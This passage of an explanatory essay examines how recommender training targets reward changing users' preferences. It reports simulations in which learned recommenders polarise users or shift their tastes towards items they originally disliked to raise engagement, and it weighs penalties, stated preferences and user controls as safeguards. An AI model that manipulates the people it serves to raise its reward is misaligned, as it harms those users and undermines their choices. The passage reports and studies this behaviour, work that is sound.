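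The survey measures the viewer's immediate experience, which may differ from how they feel about an evening of videos. It also appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so it provides little data on videos that people leave at once. Satisfied viewers engaged more than usual with the video and dissatisfied viewers engaged less, which suggests that people answer sincerely, but also that their behaviour already contains some of the same information.

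A much larger experiment ranked posts by their likely social effects instead of stated preferences. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users for six months. It assigned 9,386 people to normal ranking or one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts, posts that appeal across party lines, and reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being.

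In that experiment, an operator would have called the change a success based on time on X alone, but a failure based on reported experience. The lack of a detectable effect on well-being also shows how hard it would be to train a recommender directly on what is good for people.

### The argument for a short-sighted target

The main counter-argument is that leaving long-term effects out of the training target, as cross-entropy does, is a safeguard. Unlike a one-step prediction loss, a long-horizon reward gives a model credit for changing users, because a user who has become easier to retain produces a higher reward from then on. A capable learner should therefore find ways to change users, and some of those changes will be ones the users would not have chosen.

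The difference is easy to see in the formulas. The loss $-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$ on a fixed log concerns interactions that have already happened, so nothing the model predicts can alter them. Under a long-horizon reward, the value of showing item $a$ to a user with tastes $u$ is

$$r(u,a) + \gamma\,V(u'),$$

where $u'$ stands for the user's tastes afterwards and $V$ for all future reward. Suppose a series of recommendations lowers the chance of return tomorrow by three percentage points but raises it by one point on every later day. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the total effect is $-0.03 + 0.01 \times 19 = +0.16$ discounted return days. A one-day reward would count against these recommendations, while the long-horizon reward favours them, whether the user has found a new interest or a new compulsion.

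*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one scores −100, and each later one scores +100, so turning him into a conspiracy theorist raises the total reward from the third step onward. The paper proves a more general result for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences. If a permanent change in the user raises the average reward per step, a reward that adds up the user's responses will favour that change once the horizon is long enough.

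Two simulations show algorithms acting on such incentives. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender that chose 30 articles in a row from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. They programmed the simulated users to become more likely to click on their own side's articles after seeing the other side's. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other, and no chance could exceed 75%. If ten right-wing articles were enough to raise the left-wing figure to that limit, showing those ten first and left-wing articles afterwards would bring 16 clicks on average, compared with 12 from showing left-wing articles throughout.

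The recommender learned a strategy of this kind. It mostly spent the first quarter of the sequence finding out the user's politics, the second quarter showing articles from the other side, and the rest showing articles from the user's own side. It gave the centrist, whose tastes it couldn't change, what they already liked. However, similar rewards came from a crude rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source. The recommender therefore gained little by polarising users, yet repeated training runs led to the same strategy.

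*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect to find more engaging. It scores the items users chose by three sets of tastes: their tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Training | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
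|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced the most engagement, but it did so by recommending items that users would originally have found worthless on average. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting where changing users would increase engagement. Like the polarisation experiment, this shows what an algorithm can learn under suitable conditions, but not how often those conditions occur on real services.

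### Short horizons also change users

The same table suggests that short-sighted training isn't safe either. The system trained only on immediate engagement also shifted people's tastes, and its recommendations scored about a third as well by users' initial tastes as by their current ones. That system used reinforcement learning with a one-step reward, but repeated next-item training can have a similar effect. In the retraining example, exposure moved towards the most clickable item without any long-term reward. If exposure also made people like an item more, their tastes would shift towards it too. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that concerns about reinforcement learning become relevant to any predictive model once engineers deploy it and update it with new data.

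The way engineers select models can bring back an incentive that a short-sighted loss hides, which is to make future data easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a model that predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero. The best prediction is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to predict zero. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs several models side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often gave up current accuracy to make later predictions easier.

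They found a related effect in a simulated news service, where seeing a topic increased users' interest in it and users who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster but also caused larger changes in users' interests and in who used the service. Ordinary training changed users too, because the simulation made that unavoidable. Companies that train with cross-entropy but launch whichever model does best in a long retention test are also selecting for effects on users, though far more slowly.

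A longer horizon can even remove bad influence. Clickbait maximises the next click but loses users' trust, and only a system that counts later visits will detect that loss. But Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

### From incentive to behaviour

A reward for changing users doesn't guarantee that a system will learn to change them. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between tampering that an algorithm could learn and tampering that its trained policy carries out. Learning to tamper with real users would take a lot of data. Detecting a realistic effect of one video on whether users return the next day can take hundreds of thousands of showings, and a plan to change someone's tastes involves many videos whose effects depend on each other. Deployed systems also have less freedom than the simulated ones. Kuaishou's retention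 system, for example, only adjusted eight weights on existing predictions.

This makes elaborate, personalised manipulation unlikely in the systems described so far, but an algorithm could still slowly change the preferences of millions of users without planning to. For example, it could learn that a certain style of video raises retention on average without explicitly representing anyone's tastes. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

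Some changes of taste are also welcome. The listener in Knight's model gained by learning to like an unfamiliar genre, and people use language courses and therapy apps because they want to change. We cannot distinguish these cases from Bob's using the formulas alone. If Bob were shown exercise videos that he initially dislikes instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could stay the same, but most people would reverse their judgement of the outcome.

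The counter-argument is therefore a strong reason for operators to check how long-term rewards affect users, but a weak reason to return to plain cross-entropy. Training on cross-entropy can also change users, and it doesn't measure whether they later regret the change.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

One proposal is to penalise changes in preferences. The penalised system in the 2022 simulation maximised the sum over time of

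$$\hat r(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{random}}),$$

which values an item by the user's current tastes, initial tastes, and tastes under random recommendations. With equal weights, this raised the total of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05. That improvement is partly circular, since the total is what the system was trained to maximise. Carroll and colleagues call the cost in engagement slight, but the drop from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%.

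The penalty also discourages welcome changes. Suppose a listener values jazz at −1 now and would still value it at −1 after random recommendations, but would come to value it at +1 if the system introduced it. Jazz then scores −1 in total, while familiar pop valued at 0.5 in all three cases scores 1.5, so the system would have no reason to introduce jazz. On a real service, engineers would also have to infer tastes from clicks, using an assumed model of how people choose. In simulation, the method coped with a somewhat inaccurate model, but nobody can observe real tastes to check the result.

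Other rules for deciding which preferences count have similar problems. The 2024 paper compares eight. Judging by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, while judging by their final preferences permits any influence the person later approves of. A stricter rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no system, which in Bob's case rules out every policy except doing nothing.

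Stated preferences can correct for some impulsive behaviour, but recommendations can influence survey answers too. If Bob comes to believe conspiracy theories, he will report being satisfied with them. An operator could ask people in advance what they want to see more of, then check months later whether they are happy with what they were shown. This would catch changes that people regret, but not changes they have come to accept.

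User controls leave more of the decision to the individual. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, reports that Facebook has let people describe their interests in their own words since October 2026, and that Instagram and TikTok offer topic controls. But Facebook combines these instructions with its existing signals, and TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. If an instruction is one input among many, later clicks can outweigh it. Trattner argues that when a user pauses or removes a topic, the choice should hold for its stated period even if they read a related article. This means enforcing the choice like a business ban, with a filter after the model, although the filter will miss items the service has miscategorized.

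The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. This lets users turn off personalisation but not correct it. Trattner points out that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.
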